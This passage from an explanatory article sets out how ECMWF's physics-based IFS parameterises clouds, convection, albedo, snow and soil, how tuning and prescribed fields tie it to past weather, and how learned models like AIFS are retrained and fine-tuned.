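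These approximate rules are called parameterisations. ECMWF's *Atmospheric physics* describes them as a mix of statistical methods and simplified physical models that express the effects of small processes in terms of quantities the weather model computes.

At each time step, the IFS first calculates how the wind moves air, heat and moisture. The parameterisations then work on each column of air separately. They use the box averages of wind, temperature, humidity and cloud, the changes the wind has just caused, and the properties of the surface to calculate rates of change, such as a warming of 0.5 °C an hour at a height of 6 km. The model usually applies the change from one process before it computes the next, so the cloud scheme starts from the temperature and humidity that the convection scheme has produced. The parameterisations also supply much of what people read in a forecast, including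 rain, cloud cover and the temperature two metres above the ground.

The full radiation calculation takes so much computing that the IFS runs it only once an hour and on a coarser grid, with approximate updates in between.

### Cloud cover from humidity

Jakob and Miller (2003), in *Parameterization of Physical Processes*, list the properties that a cloud scheme has to provide to a model, including how much of the grid box is cloudy, how deep the cloud is, whether it consists of water or ice, and how large its particles are.

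The classic rule for the first of these uses only relative humidity:

C = 1 − √( (1 − RH) / (1 − RHc) )

C is the cloudy share of the box, RH is the average relative humidity of the box, and RHc is the humidity at which cloud begins to form. The rule allows cloud to form when the average humidity is below 100% because some parts of the box are moister than others.

The square root comes from a simple assumption. Inside the cloud, the relative humidity is 1. In the clear part it starts at RHc and rises steadily towards 1 as the cloud spreads, so it equals RHc + C(1 − RHc). The average shortfall from saturation is then

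1 − RH = (1 − C)² (1 − RHc),

and solving for C gives the rule.

At a relative humidity of 90%, the cloudy share is 0.29 if RHc is 0.8 and 0.42 if RHc is 0.7. Suppose that on a summer afternoon 800 watts of sunlight per square metre reach the cloud, and the cloudy part lets 40% through. The ground then gets about 660 watts per square metre on average in the first case and 600 in the second, so a modest change in RHc reduces the sunlight by about 60 watts per square metre. The extra cloud therefore cools the ground during the day, but at night it has a warming effect because clouds send heat back towards the ground.

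Total cloud cover also depends on how clouds at different heights line up. Two layers that are each 30% cloudy cover 30% of the sky if the clouds in one lie exactly above those in the other, and 51% if their positions are unrelated. For neighbouring layers, the IFS uses a value between these extremes that depends on latitude and the distance between the layers.

### The current cloud scheme in the IFS

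The IFS carries cloud water, cloud ice, rain, snow and the fraction of each grid box covered by cloud forward from one time step to the next, rather than deriving cloud cover from humidity alone, as it once did. Two boxes with 90% humidity can therefore have different amounts of cloud. For example, one may contain the spreading top of a recent thunderstorm while the other is clear.

For liquid cloud water, the scheme adds up gains and losses:

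change in cloud water = net transport + outflow from storms + condensation + melted ice − evaporation − growth of ice crystals − conversion to rain − capture by falling snow

The condensation term still uses the old threshold. New cloud forms only when the average humidity exceeds a critical value, which is 80% through most of the atmosphere and rises to 100% at the ground. The air must also be getting closer to saturation, usually because it is rising and cooling, so moist air that is sinking forms no new cloud.

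For example, a clear box might hold an average of 9 grams of water vapour per kilogram of air, with saturation at 10 grams. The scheme assumes that the vapour varies evenly across the box, from 8 to 10 grams. If the air cools by about 0.3 °C, saturation falls to 9.8 grams. The moistest tenth of the box is now above that level, so the cloudy share rises from 0 to 0.1.

Clouds in the model evaporate when air sinks and warms, or when dry air mixes in at their edges. The model sets a fixed base rate for this mixing and multiplies it by 20 where deep storms are active and by 200 among most small fair-weather clouds. Before the version introduced in May 2026, evaporation from sinking and warming did not shrink the cloudy area until all the cloud's water was gone. Now the area shrinks as the water evaporates.

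Cloud water turns to rain more slowly when it is divided among many small droplets, because they take longer to merge into raindrops. For this step, the IFS assumes 50 droplets per cubic centimetre over the sea and 300 over land, regardless of how much dust or pollution is in the air that day. With equal amounts of cloud water, the first raindrops therefore form about 25 times more slowly over land. Doubling the cloud water makes them form five and a half times faster. ECMWF warns that even small changes to processes like these can have a large effect on clouds, rain and radiation.

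### When storms form and how much air they lift

A separate scheme represents convection, the rise of warm, moist air in showers and thunderstorms. It first calculates what would happen if a small parcel of air rose from near the ground. The parcel starts 0.2 to 1 °C warmer than its surroundings, depending on how strongly the ground is heating the air, and mixes with the surrounding air as it rises.

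If the parcel's moisture condenses and the parcel keeps rising through a layer at least 200 hPa thick, or roughly 2 km, the scheme treats the column as a deep storm. It treats a thinner cloud as shallow convection and applies a different rule. If air from near the ground does not produce a deep storm, the scheme repeats the calculation with air from higher levels. Near the threshold, a small error in temperature or humidity can change whether the model forecasts a thunderstorm or dry weather.

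The scheme then sets how much air a deep storm lifts. In simplified form,

air lifted ∝ available energy / τ

The available energy measures how buoyant the rising air is over the depth of the cloud. τ, the time the storm takes to use up that energy, depends on the cloud's depth divided by the average updraught speed. For a cloud 12 km deep with an average updraught of 5 m/s, this ratio is 40 minutes, and a small factor for the 9 km grid raises τ to about 45 minutes. If the real storm used the same energy in half that time, its rain would be more intense and shorter than forecast.

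Dry surrounding air weakens a storm. The scheme represents this by mixing twice as much outside air into the storm when the relative humidity is 50% as when it is 90%.

Becker and colleagues compared the scheme's output with observed rain, and ECMWF reports that the scheme underestimated extreme rain. It also hindered the movement of large, organised storm systems, especially when the air was only weakly unstable but the wind brought in plenty of moisture. The rule depended mainly on the energy in the column and too little on the moisture flowing in from the sides.

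In autumn 2021, ECMWF added a term for that inflow. The same upgrade addressed a lack of storms over land at night and reduced the number of rain cells that stayed in one place and rained too hard. The old physics could therefore produce too little rain from travelling storm systems and too much from stationary ones. The ERA5 rainfall used to train most learned models still comes from the old physics.

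Until a further correction in May 2026, rain and snow from the convection scheme mostly fell in the column where they formed. Now 40% of the rain and snow from deep storms passes to the cloud scheme, where the wind can carry it. Snow that falls 3 km at 1.5 m/s takes 2,000 seconds, and a 15 m/s wind moves it 30 km in that time, more than three grid boxes. ECMWF says the change improves rain forecasts near coasts and mountains.

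Even a perfect scheme would give only the average rainfall over a grid box. If a cloudburst drops 60 mm on a fifth of the box and nothing elsewhere, the correct forecast for the box is 12 mm.

### How the IFS sets albedo

The IFS divides each land box among different surfaces, such as low vegetation, trees, bare soil and snow. It computes a separate temperature for each surface, but all the surfaces exchange heat with the same column of air. The box's albedo is the average of the surfaces' albedos, weighted by the area each covers.

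| Surface | Albedo | How the IFS sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare ground and vegetation | Varies with place, month and height of the sun | Prescribed monthly values from five years of satellite data, adjusted for the sun's height |
| Snow in the open | 0.50–0.85 | Computed from ageing, melting and new snowfall |
| Snow under trees | In observations, about 0.3 after heavy snow and 0.2 a few days later | Prescribed from observations |
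| Snow on glaciers and ice sheets | 0.65–0.82 | Computed since May 2026, fixed at 0.82 before |
| Bare glacier ice | 0.40 | Fixed |
| Sea ice | Value for dry snow in winter, for bare ice in summer | Prescribed monthly values |
| Open water | 0.06 for scattered light; for direct light, 0.03 with the sun overhead and 0.15 with it 10° above the horizon | Fixed for scattered light, formula for direct light |

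The prescribed albedo values do not respond to the weather in the forecast. In the model, a meadow that has turned brown in a drought has the same albedo as in any other August, and a summer snowfall does not brighten the sea ice. The sea-ice values were made for the Arctic, and the IFS shifts them by six months for the Antarctic.

Snow in the open is where the model computes most. While the snow stays frozen, its albedo falls by 0.008 a day. Once it melts, the albedo decays much faster towards 0.5:

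new albedo = 0.5 + (old albedo − 0.5) × exp(−0.24 × days)

Fresh snow raises the albedo again, and 10 kg per square metre restores it to the full 0.85. The table shows how the albedo changes without new snow, and how much sunlight the surface absorbs out of 800 watts per square metre.

| Days since snowfall | Frozen snow | Melting snow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85, absorbs 120 W | 0.85, absorbs 120 W |
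| 4 | 0.82, absorbs 146 W | 0.63, absorbs 293 W |
| 10 | 0.77, absorbs 184 W | 0.53, absorbs 375 W |

After four days, the melting snow absorbs twice as much sunlight as the frozen snow, which makes it melt even faster. A temperature error of a degree or two near freezing can make a model start this process too early or too late.

The model does not know where the patches of snow lie, but it estimates how much of the box they cover:

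share covered = tanh( depth / (2.5 cm × density / 100) )

Depth is in centimetres and density in kilograms per cubic metre. Five centimetres of fresh snow with a density of 100 cover 96% of the box. The same depth of old, settled snow with a density of 300 covers only 58%, because by then the snow has usually melted or blown away in places. If the old snow has an albedo of 0.7 and the ground around it 0.2, the average albedo of the box is 0.49.

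### From albedo to temperature and snowmelt

With 800 watts of sunlight per square metre, a surface with an albedo of 0.15 absorbs 680 watts, one with 0.25 absorbs 600, and snow with 0.80 absorbs 160.

The first two values could both describe farmland, but they differ by 80 watts per square metre. Part of that energy warms the soil, evaporates water or leaves as heat radiation. If half of it warms the air for six hours, the air gains about 860,000 joules per square metre. Warming the lowest kilometre of air by 1 °C takes about 1.2 million joules per square metre, so the afternoon would be about 0.7 °C warmer over the darker surface. That is small compared with the temperature rise in a heatwave, but large enough to determine whether a forecast passes a record.

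Once snow has reached 0 °C, the energy it absorbs goes into melting, which takes 334,000 joules per kilogram. If all 160 watts went into melting, the snow would lose 1.7 mm of water an hour. With an albedo of 0.70, it would absorb 240 watts and lose 2.6 mm an hour.

The error in air temperature can become much larger when the snow runs out. The IFS keeps the surface of melting snow close to 0 °C, since extra energy melts the snow instead of warming it. If the modelled snow lasts two days longer than the real snow, the forecast surface stays near freezing when the real ground may already be at 15 °C in the sun. An albedo that is slightly too high can therefore make the model underpredict unusual spring warmth, and it also delays the modelled meltwater that feeds a flood.

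### Heat over dry soil

Evaporation often affects extreme heat more than albedo does. Evaporating 0.36 mm of water an hour uses 250 watts per square metre, energy that would otherwise mostly warm the air and the ground.

In the IFS, the ease with which plants release water depends on soil moisture. It is zero at the wilting point, where roots can no longer draw water, and reaches its maximum at field capacity, the amount that soil holds after draining. The model used to draw a straight line between the two, so soil halfway between them gave 50% of the maximum. Since the version of late 2024 it has used a curve:

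new share = 2 × old share − (old share)²

Soil at the halfway point now gives 75%, so half-dry land evaporates more water than before.

If the old line reduced the energy used for evaporation from 250 to 200 watts per square metre, and the other 50 watts warmed the lowest kilometre of air for eight hours, the forecast would be 1.2 °C hotter. ECMWF made the change to match the behaviour of real soils more closely. Researchers would have to run both versions on the same heatwaves to find out how much the change improves forecasts, because another error, such as too much cloud, may have offset the old one.

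### Cold over snow

On a clear, calm night, snow loses heat quickly, and the air just above it can be far colder than the air 20 metres up. The lowest layer of the IFS is about 20 metres thick, so the model relies on an assumption about how temperature changes within that layer.

Hogan and Bozzo tested different assumptions about the temperature at the bottom of this layer. One extends the trend from the air above, and another takes the midpoint between that value and the surface temperature. The choice changed forecasts of the temperature two metres above the ground by up to 4 °C, mainly because carbon dioxide near the ground emits heat radiation down to the surface. ECMWF uses the midpoint and says that a more realistic temperature profile could improve the model. The 4 °C is the largest difference between two versions of the model, not a measured forecast error, but it is larger than the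 margin by which many cold records are broken. Forecasts should be most sensitive to this choice on nights when the temperature changes sharply with height near the ground.

Another weakness, until 2023, was that the IFS treated all the snow on the ground as one layer with one temperature, so the surface cooled too slowly. A net loss of 10 watts per square metre for six hours cools half a metre of fairly light snow by about 1 °C, but it would cool the top 7.5 cm alone by about 6.5 °C if no heat came up from below. Real snow insulates well, so its surface behaves more like the thin layer. The IFS now uses up to five layers, with a top layer 7.5 cm thick over flat land once the snow is deep enough.

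Modeling snow as a single thick layer would tend to make the coldest nights too warm. This may have contributed to HRES's warm error in the coldest Arctic air in 2020, at least over land. But GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had a similar error without any snow scheme, so the single layer cannot be the whole explanation.

### What a finer grid changes

When the grid spacing falls below about 8 km, the model's own equations begin to produce large updraughts. Meteorologists call this range the grey zone, because the equations and the convection scheme then both produce part of the same storm. To avoid counting that part twice, the IFS slows the scheme as the grid gets finer by increasing its adjustment time, τ. For the same cloud and updraught speed, τ is about 1.5 times its basic value at a spacing of 4 km, 2.9 times at 2 km and 5.3 times at 1 km. At 2 km the scheme therefore lifts only about a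 third as much air as it would with the basic value, and the equations have to produce the rest of the lifting.

A finer grid also separates a snowy ridge from the green valley below it and sharpens coastlines and fronts. Some errors remain, as in the 600 m simulation of the High Plains cold front mentioned earlier.

No practical grid is fine enough to resolve individual cloud droplets. At 300 droplets per cubic centimetre, a cloudy cube of air 100 metres on each side contains 300 trillion of them, so a model with a 100 m grid still needs rules for how they merge, freeze and evaporate. Near the tops of cold clouds, liquid droplets can survive in a layer too thin for the IFS to represent, so the model has to slow the growth of ice crystals there to keep them from using up the droplets too soon. How snow ages and soil dries also depends on processes at the scale of grains and pores, so a finer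 grid still uses the same formulas and applies them to smaller areas.

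## In what sense are physics-based models tied to past weather?

Physics-based models depend on past weather through some of their constants and through fields such as vegetation and aerosol (fine particles of smoke, dust, salt and pollution), which they often take from averages of past years. Their basic equations do not depend on past weather. The effect on forecasts is usually small, but average fields leave out heavy wildfire smoke, and this omission can make a temperature forecast several degrees too high.

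*The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017), a paper by climate modellers, similarly describes climate models as "well-understood physics combined with a number of heuristic process representations". Weather models have much the same structure, and their parts depend on the past to different degrees.

| Part of the model | Example | Where the values come from | Tie to past weather |
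|---|---|---|---|
| Physical laws | How much vapour air can hold | Theory and the properties of water | None |
| Measured constants | How clouds at different heights line up | Aircraft, radar or detailed simulations | Weak, through the clouds that researchers sampled |
| Tuned constants | How fast ice crystals fall | Adjustment until the results match observations | Direct |
| Prescribed fields | Leaf area, albedo | Averages of past years | Direct |

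### Laws and measured constants

Mass and energy are conserved in any climate, and the link between temperature and water vapour also stays the same. ECMWF computes the vapour pressure at which air is saturated over water as

e = 611.21 × exp( 17.502 (T − 273.16) / (T − 32.19) ),

with e in pascals and T in kelvins. The formula is empirical, but it describes water, not the weather of any period. Saturation pressure rises by about 7% per degree near freezing and by 5.5% at 40 °C. Between 25 and 27 °C it rises by 13% in total, so the model can give a storm in record-warm air the right limit on its moisture without any past example.

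Physics-based models simplify some physical laws. For example, condensing vapour releases slightly less heat at higher temperatures, but the IFS uses a constant value, which is about 3% too high at 30 °C. This approximation does not depend on past weather.

Measured constants can contain a trace of the usual weather. The IFS estimates how well the clouds in neighbouring layers line up from radar observations at several latitudes:

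overlap = exp( −distance / z₀ ), where z₀ = 0.75 + 2.149 cos²(latitude)

Distance and z₀ are in kilometres. An overlap of 1 means the clouds lie exactly above one another, and 0 means their positions are unrelated. For layers 1 km apart, the formula gives 0.71 at the equator and 0.46 at 60° north. A thunderstorm over Helsinki therefore gets the overlap typical of its latitude, even if its clouds are stacked as vertically as a tropical storm's.

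A rule can also be crude without being tied to past weather. The IFS calculates how clouds reflect sunlight using the number of droplets, which depends on the number of particles in the air. It estimates the number of particles from the wind speed, using a formula that researchers derived for sea salt but that the model also applies over land. On a calm, smoggy day in Delhi, the model therefore uses the lowest droplet number the formula allows over land, 120 per cubic centimetre, which would be wrong in any decade.

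### How developers tune a model

Measurements leave many constants uncertain, and developers choose these by tuning:

1. They pick uncertain constants that strongly affect the results, and set a plausible range for each.
2. They run the model over a past period with different values.
3. They compare the results with observations.
4. They keep the values with the smallest errors and repeat the process.

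Climate model developers often adjust the fall speed of ice crystals so that the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it loses to space are each close to the observed 240 watts per square metre. Crystals that fall faster leave less ice cloud, which increases both flows.

Developers cannot try every combination of constants, because ten constants with three values each would give 59,049 versions of the model. They therefore often change one or two constants at a time, or let an algorithm search. *Reduced Cloud Cover Errors in a Hybrid AI-Climate Model Through Equation Discovery* (2025) describes a search with 830 simulations, of which 741 covered a single day and the rest a week, a month or a year. Using the day-long runs alone, the search lowered one constant, the number of cloud droplets over the sea, from 80 to about 42 per cubic centimetre. *Efficient Parameter Calibration of Numerical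 Weather Prediction Models* (2026) applies a search to the regional weather model WRF to find the constants that minimise its forecast errors in two weather variables.

In 2014, Hourdin's group surveyed 23 climate modelling centres, and 22 reported adjusting constants in their models. Centres most commonly adjusted the rules for cloud droplets and ice, with 65% doing so frequently, while 79% occasionally adjusted the albedo of snow.

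Weather centres also judge changes to a model by how well it forecasts recent weather. *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, 2025) reports that ECMWF compared the IFS version of May 2026 with the old one on more than 420 forecasts from May 2024 to July 2025. At any one place, only about four of those forecasts would start on a day among the hottest 1%. Whether a change looks like an improvement therefore depends mostly on how well the model forecasts ordinary weather.

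### Errors that cancel in familiar weather

Tuning can hide one error behind another. Suppose the sunlight reaching the ground, in watts per square metre, is

sunlight = 800 × (1 − cloud cover × share reflected).

In this example, real clouds reflect 40% of the light. The model's cloud cover is always 10 percentage points too low, and its developers have unknowingly compensated by making its clouds reflect 50%.

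| Day | Real cloud cover | Real sunlight | Model's cloud cover | Model's sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 50% | 640 | 40% | 640 |
| Nearly clear | 10% | 768 | 0% | 800 |
| Nearly overcast | 90% | 512 | 80% | 480 |

The errors cancel only on the usual day. If half of the extra 32 watts on the nearly clear day warmed the lowest kilometre of air for six hours, the forecast would be about 0.3 °C too hot.

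Correcting only one error makes the forecast for a usual day worse. With the right cloud cover of 50% and the wrong reflection, the model would calculate 600 watts instead of 640. Hourdin and colleagues note that, for this reason, a better rule can lower a model's scores, and that weather centres have known about this problem for decades. It may delay improvements, because a centre has little reason to adopt a change that makes its forecasts worse.

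ECMWF had this problem with aerosol. Stockdale, Senan and colleagues explain in *A new time-varying tropospheric aerosol climatology for the IFS* that the centre had adjusted its old aerosol field to suit the IFS, then developed the IFS around that field. The adjustments included what they call an "arbitrary reduction" of summer aerosol over Africa, made to protect forecast scores. When the team put in a better-founded field and changed nothing else, the scores became noticeably worse. Updating the particles' optical properties as well mostly solved the problem. The IFS also adds a uniform thin background haze to the aerosol it represents explicitly. The team had hoped to remove or reduce this haze, but had to keep it to preserve the scores.

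Errors that cancelled in the past can stop cancelling when the climate changes. Suppose one climate model has a net heating of 1.7 watts per square metre and warms by 0.5 °C per watt, which gives 0.85 °C. A second model exaggerates the cooling from pollution, so its net heating is only 1.2 watts, but it warms by 0.7 °C per watt, which gives 0.84 °C. Both match the past. If greenhouse gases then add 3 watts, total warming is about 2.4 °C in the first model and 2.9 °C in the second. Hourdin and colleagues warn of this kind of error. They also describe an American climate model that could match twentieth-century warming better if its cloud droplets turned to rain at a smaller size than observations support.

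A ten-day forecast is too short for errors of that kind to build up. But faults in the approximate rules themselves appear within the first few days of a run, according to *Benefits of Deterministic and Stochastic Tendency Adjustments in a Climate Model* (2023). Compensating errors therefore matter for weather forecasts too.

One safeguard is to rule out values that are clearly wrong instead of searching for a single best set. Another is to check whether a constant needs different values in different regions. If it does, the rule itself probably needs changing.

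### Which fields describe past years?

The IFS also needs maps of the land surface and of the gases and particles in the air. Many of these maps are fixed in advance, and ECMWF notes that the fixed ones do not depend on the starting conditions or on how far the forecast has run.

| Field in the IFS | Years it describes | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Albedo of snow-free land | Five years of satellite data | By month |
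| Land cover | 2019 | Fixed |
| Leaf area | Average of 2010–2019 | By month |
| Glacier outlines | 1999–2001 in Greenland, 2010–2016 in Antarctica, 2017 for most others | Fixed |
| Aerosol, for sunlight and heat radiation | 2003–2013 until the revision of May 2026 | By month |
| Ozone | Average of past years until 2023 | Now computed during the forecast |
| Carbon dioxide, methane and similar gases | Current year, from observations and a scenario | By month and year |
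| Sea-surface temperature and sea ice | Current conditions | Computed by an ocean and ice model |

ECMWF has made several of these less dependent on past averages. An update in late 2024 introduced the current land cover and leaf area maps. Ozone now varies with the forecast, although the simplified chemistry behind it uses coefficients fitted to past ozone analyses. The May 2026 version takes sea-surface temperatures directly from the ocean model everywhere and lets the thickness of sea ice and the snow on it vary.

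The model still uses average vegetation. If drought has killed the leaves in a region, it keeps the leaf area of a typical month from 2010–2019, so it tends to evaporate too much water and forecast too little heat. The model does compute how the albedo of snow changes during the forecast. But according to ECMWF's user guide, the starting albedo of snow-covered areas combines satellite and ground observations with a ten-day climatological average, so past years still have some influence.

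### How large are the resulting forecast errors?

The clearest measured cases involve aerosol. Most operational weather models do not take in current aerosol concentrations, according to *A Study on the Influence of Air Pollution on Temperature Forecast Skill* (Zhang, Lei and Cheng, 2023). A model that uses average concentrations instead will have the wrong aerosol values on any day with unusually clean or dirty air, even if the average is recent.

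Smoke causes the largest errors. In June 2015, smoke from major fires spread from central Canada across the eastern United States. It lowered daytime temperatures in the upper Midwest by roughly 2–5 °C, and forecasts missed the drop. Mass and Ovens, in *Adding wildfire smoke in real-time WRF forecasts*, report that smoke has at times lowered maximum temperatures in the western United States by as much as 10–15 °F (about 6–8 °C). They write that the WRF model was "too cool" on several of these days, but presumably mean "too warm", since a model that omits smoke lets too much sunlight through. Errors of this size could make a model forecast extreme heat on a day that is only ordinarily warm.

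The errors are smaller over longer periods. In *Aerosol as a critical factor causing forecast biases of air temperature*, Huang and Ding (2021) compared one-day forecasts from the American GFS model with observations. In regions with a lot of aerosol, the monthly average error ranged from −1.5 to +1.5 °C. Aerosol may not explain all of that error, but the timing of errors in a related model supports a link. *Statistical Evaluation of the Temperature Forecast Error in the Lower-Level Troposphere* examined forecasts for past dates, re-run with the American global ensemble. It found large temperature errors over northern India, Africa, South America and China, and the average error one day ahead was largest in the month when aerosol peaked. The errors in the operational forecasts were smaller.

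Errors from an outdated average build up more slowly. Sulphate pollution over Europe fell sharply between 1981–2000 and 2001–2020, so more sunlight reached the ground. Stockdale and colleagues ran summer forecasts from 1 May of each year, once with the fixed aerosol field and once with a new one that changes over the decades. In the eastern Mediterranean, the forecasts with the changing field warmed several tenths of a degree more between the two periods, which brought their trend closer to ERA5's.

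Further north, updating the aerosol field with a newer average was not enough, because the model lacked a necessary process. With less sulphate in the air, clouds should become less bright and let through more sunlight. The IFS rules for cloud droplets did not use the aerosol field, so the model missed this effect. It did include a weaker, opposite effect, in which cleaner air absorbs less sunlight, stays slightly cooler and forms more cloud. Over much of northern Europe, this extra cloud cancelled the whole gain in sunlight from the cleaner air, and in places the model cooled.

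The new field draws on simulations for 1951–2019 and uses nine-year averages, so its latest average is centred on 2015. ECMWF planned to use it first in seasonal forecasts and the ERA6 reanalysis, and later in its other forecasts.

The aerosol revision of May 2026 had mixed effects on medium-range forecasts. The revision, together with changes to convection and to the order of the calculations, improved forecasts of tropical temperatures and winds higher in the atmosphere by up to 7%. But Polichtchouk and colleagues report that the changes to the model's physics, including the aerosol field, made forecasts of tropical temperature near the ground 1–2% worse because the land became slightly too cold. This is typical of a closely tuned system, where improving one part can expose an error in another.

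### How far does the "heuristics" claim hold?

The claim is right about tuned constants and prescribed fields, but it overstates how much of a forecast they determine. Past weather sets every relationship a learned model uses to get from one state of the atmosphere to the next, but it influences only some of those relationships in a physics-based model. For example, an IFS forecast with an incorrect aerosol field still starts from the observed temperature and moves air and moisture using the same equations as any other IFS forecast.

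A global model also has to use the same values for most of its constants everywhere. Its rule for when a storm forms must work over the Congo and over Canada on the same day, so a few degrees of warming in Lyon will often bring conditions in which developers have already tested the rule elsewhere. A similar argument applies to learned models that use what they learned from storms in other regions. The argument is weaker for constants that depend on latitude or on whether a place is land or sea, and for conditions that are new everywhere.

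The dependence on past weather probably matters most for heavy rain. If the air over a city is 2 °C warmer than in any earlier storm, the equations correctly allow it to hold about 13% more vapour. But the model calculates how quickly a thunderstorm turns that vapour into rain using approximate rules, with constants that developers chose because they worked in past storms. The model can therefore have the right amount of moisture and still forecast the wrong peak rainfall.

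The useful lead time of physics-based forecasts grew by about a day per decade while the climate warmed, so any skill lost to warming must have been smaller than the gains from better observations, computers and models. A small loss is still possible. Researchers could test for one by running a single unchanged version of a model over several decades, with a similar set of observations throughout, and checking whether its errors grow as the climate moves away from the years used for tuning.

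## How easily can each kind of model adapt to changing weather?

Learned models are much quicker to update than physics-based ones. ECMWF can train the single-forecast version of AIFS in about three days, while the last two IFS versions each came about a year and a half after the previous one. Newer training data have improved average forecasts, by up to 10% in one test, but researchers have not yet shown that such data improve forecasts of new extremes. The best-documented gains on extremes come from combining the two kinds of model.

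### What a new version of the IFS involves

ECMWF releases changes to the IFS in numbered versions called cycles. According to Biegert and colleagues, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast has typically had one or two updates a year, which generally bring slight gains in skill. Updates have been less frequent recently. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) reports that cycle 48r1 went into service on 27 June 2023. Cycle 49r1 followed in November 2024 and 50r1 on 12 May 2026. ECMWF planned a second cycle for 2026, which its *Upcoming IFS and AIFS changes with user impacts* describes mainly as a move to a new data format.

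The science in 50r1 was finished by September 2025, when ECMWF declared the cycle ready for implementation, but preparation and testing took another eight months, until May (ECMWF, 2026). ECMWF also sent some users a test batch of the new data and waited for them to confirm it. Any user who then changed their order had to repeat the check.

A cycle changes many parts of the model at once. Cycle 50r1 introduced a new ocean model, a new sea-ice model, a new aerosol field and revised rules for storms. If a better rule exposes an error that tuning had hidden, developers have to find that error too.

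A rule for one process may therefore go years without a major revision. ECMWF (2025) lists an upgrade to cloud and rain physics in 2021, the multi-layer snow scheme in 48r1 and an improved land surface in 49r1. The changes came into use at these points, but the research behind them started earlier.

Some changes to a physics-based model are quick, though. Developers can update the carbon dioxide concentration by changing one number. They can also add something unprecedented, such as smoke over a region that has never had large fires, if they know how smoke absorbs and scatters sunlight. A learned model would first need training examples of the effect.

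### What it costs to train a learned model

Training takes days or weeks. The figures for AIFS come from *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025), and those for WeatherNext 3 come from Rasp and colleagues. A chip-year is one chip working for a year. Chips differ a lot in speed, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Model | What the developers trained | Chips | Time |
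|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast (2023) | Whole model | 32 Google TPU v4 | About 4 weeks |
| AIFS Single 1.1 (2025) | Whole model | Nvidia A100 | About 3 days |
| WeatherNext 3 (2026) | Two networks | Google TPU v4 and TPU7x | 6.7 days each, 13.7 chip-years in total |
| GraphCast with a modified loss (2025) | Fine-tuning only | 1 graphics processor | About 26 days |

AIFS was trained on 16 examples at a time, with each copy of the network spread over four chips. If each copy handled one example, training used 64 chips and about 4,600 chip-hours. That would cost less than $10,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

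Fine-tuning is a small part of this. AIFS first trained on ERA5 for 260,000 steps, learning to forecast six hours ahead. Fine-tuning on ECMWF's analyses for 2016–2022 took about 7,900 steps, but these were longer because the network had to forecast increasingly far ahead, up to 72 hours. The fine-tuning steps contain about 51,000 six-hour forecasts in all. If every six-hour forecast takes equally long to compute, fine-tuning accounted for about half a day of the three.

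Testing also needs little computing. AIFS makes a ten-day forecast in two and a half minutes on one A100 chip, so starting a forecast on each day of a two-year test period takes about 30 hours in total. Shipway and colleagues say that training costs substantially less than running a physics-based model.

The human effort is harder to measure. The AIFS update has 21 authors and WeatherNext 3 has 25, and both teams relied on data that ECMWF's physics-based modellers produced. Still, AIFS Single had three releases between February 2025 and May 2026, while the IFS had one.

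### Do newer training years improve forecasts?

In 2023, GraphCast's developers examined how more recent training data affects its forecasts. They trained four versions on data that began in 1979 and ended in 2017, 2018, 2019 or 2020, then tested them all on weather from 2021. The version with the most recent data scored best, though even the one with data ending in 2017 was competitive with HRES.

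In *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026), Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues at ECMWF used a special version of AIFS to guide the IFS. They fine-tuned the AIFS version once on analyses from 2016–2020 and once on analyses from 2016–2023, and tested both on forecasts from June 2024 to February 2026. The three extra years improved the guided forecasts by up to 10%, mainly in the tropics and the southern hemisphere. The group could not tell whether the gain came from having more data or more recent data.

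The length of the first training stage seems to matter less. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that training on fewer years made no difference to skill in the northern hemisphere and only a small difference in the southern. The paper attributes this to the strong influence of fine-tuning on 2016–2022. However, these are average scores, and using fewer years also removes rare events from the training data, so a model could lose skill on extremes without a visible change in its average.

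Comparing successive versions of a model doesn't isolate the effect of newer data, because developers change other things at the same time. When ECMWF extended AIFS's fine-tuning data from two years to seven, it also added new variables and stopped the network from forecasting negative amounts of rain. Comparing different models has the same problem. In the tests on the records of 2022, WeatherNext 2 had trained on data up to 2021 and the small version of GenCast on data up to 2018, but Van Velthoven and colleagues warn that the two also differ in design and starting data.

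Adding recent years to the training data will probably have only a modest effect on forecasts of extremes. If developers add 2020–2025 to a record of 1979–2019, the new years make up 6 of 47, or 13%, and the middle of the training period moves from 1999 to 2002. Six years also contain few rare events. A heatwave that used to strike a place once in 50 years on average has an 11% chance of occurring there at least once in six years, or 31% if warming has made it three times as likely. Similar heatwaves in other regions can supply a few more examples.

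Fine-tuning gives the newest years more influence than their share of the data alone would, because the network trains on them last. The size of this effect depends on the training schedule. For WeatherNext 3, the newest data entered only in the last 5,000 of 591,000 steps, which let Google make versions with different end dates with little extra training. Of those 5,000 steps, 4,000 adjusted only the part that forecasts temperature and humidity at weather stations. The rest of the network had 1,000 steps, at a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) 700 times smaller than at the start. That may be enough to adapt to small shifts in the data, but it limits how much the network can learn about a new kind of extreme.

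ERA5 also uses the 2016 IFS physics for newer years, so a cloudburst in 2025 enters the training data with the same errors as one in 1985.

### Why a better analysis can make a learned forecast worse

Developers can compensate for ERA5's old physics by fine-tuning on ECMWF's operational analyses. But each new IFS cycle changes those analyses, and a network trained on the old ones may forecast less accurately when it starts from the new ones.

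For example, suppose the old analysis puts the air over snow-covered sea ice at −20 °C in ordinary winter weather, and a new version with better snow physics puts it at −24 °C. In the network's training data, −24 °C occurred only in unusual cold spells, which soon ended. The network therefore forecasts warming that doesn't happen, even though its starting temperature is now more accurate.

Something like this happened when ECMWF started the first version of AIFS from the new 50r1 analysis. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. ECMWF (2026) called this an "unexpected adverse reaction".

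*Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts to fix the problem using five months of data from prototypes of the new cycle. The first added a final round of fine-tuning on those months alone. Depending on the learning rate, the network either fitted the five months too closely or failed to learn how the new analysis behaves. The second mixed the new data with older analyses in the last stage of training. It worked better, and ECMWF used it for AIFS version 2.

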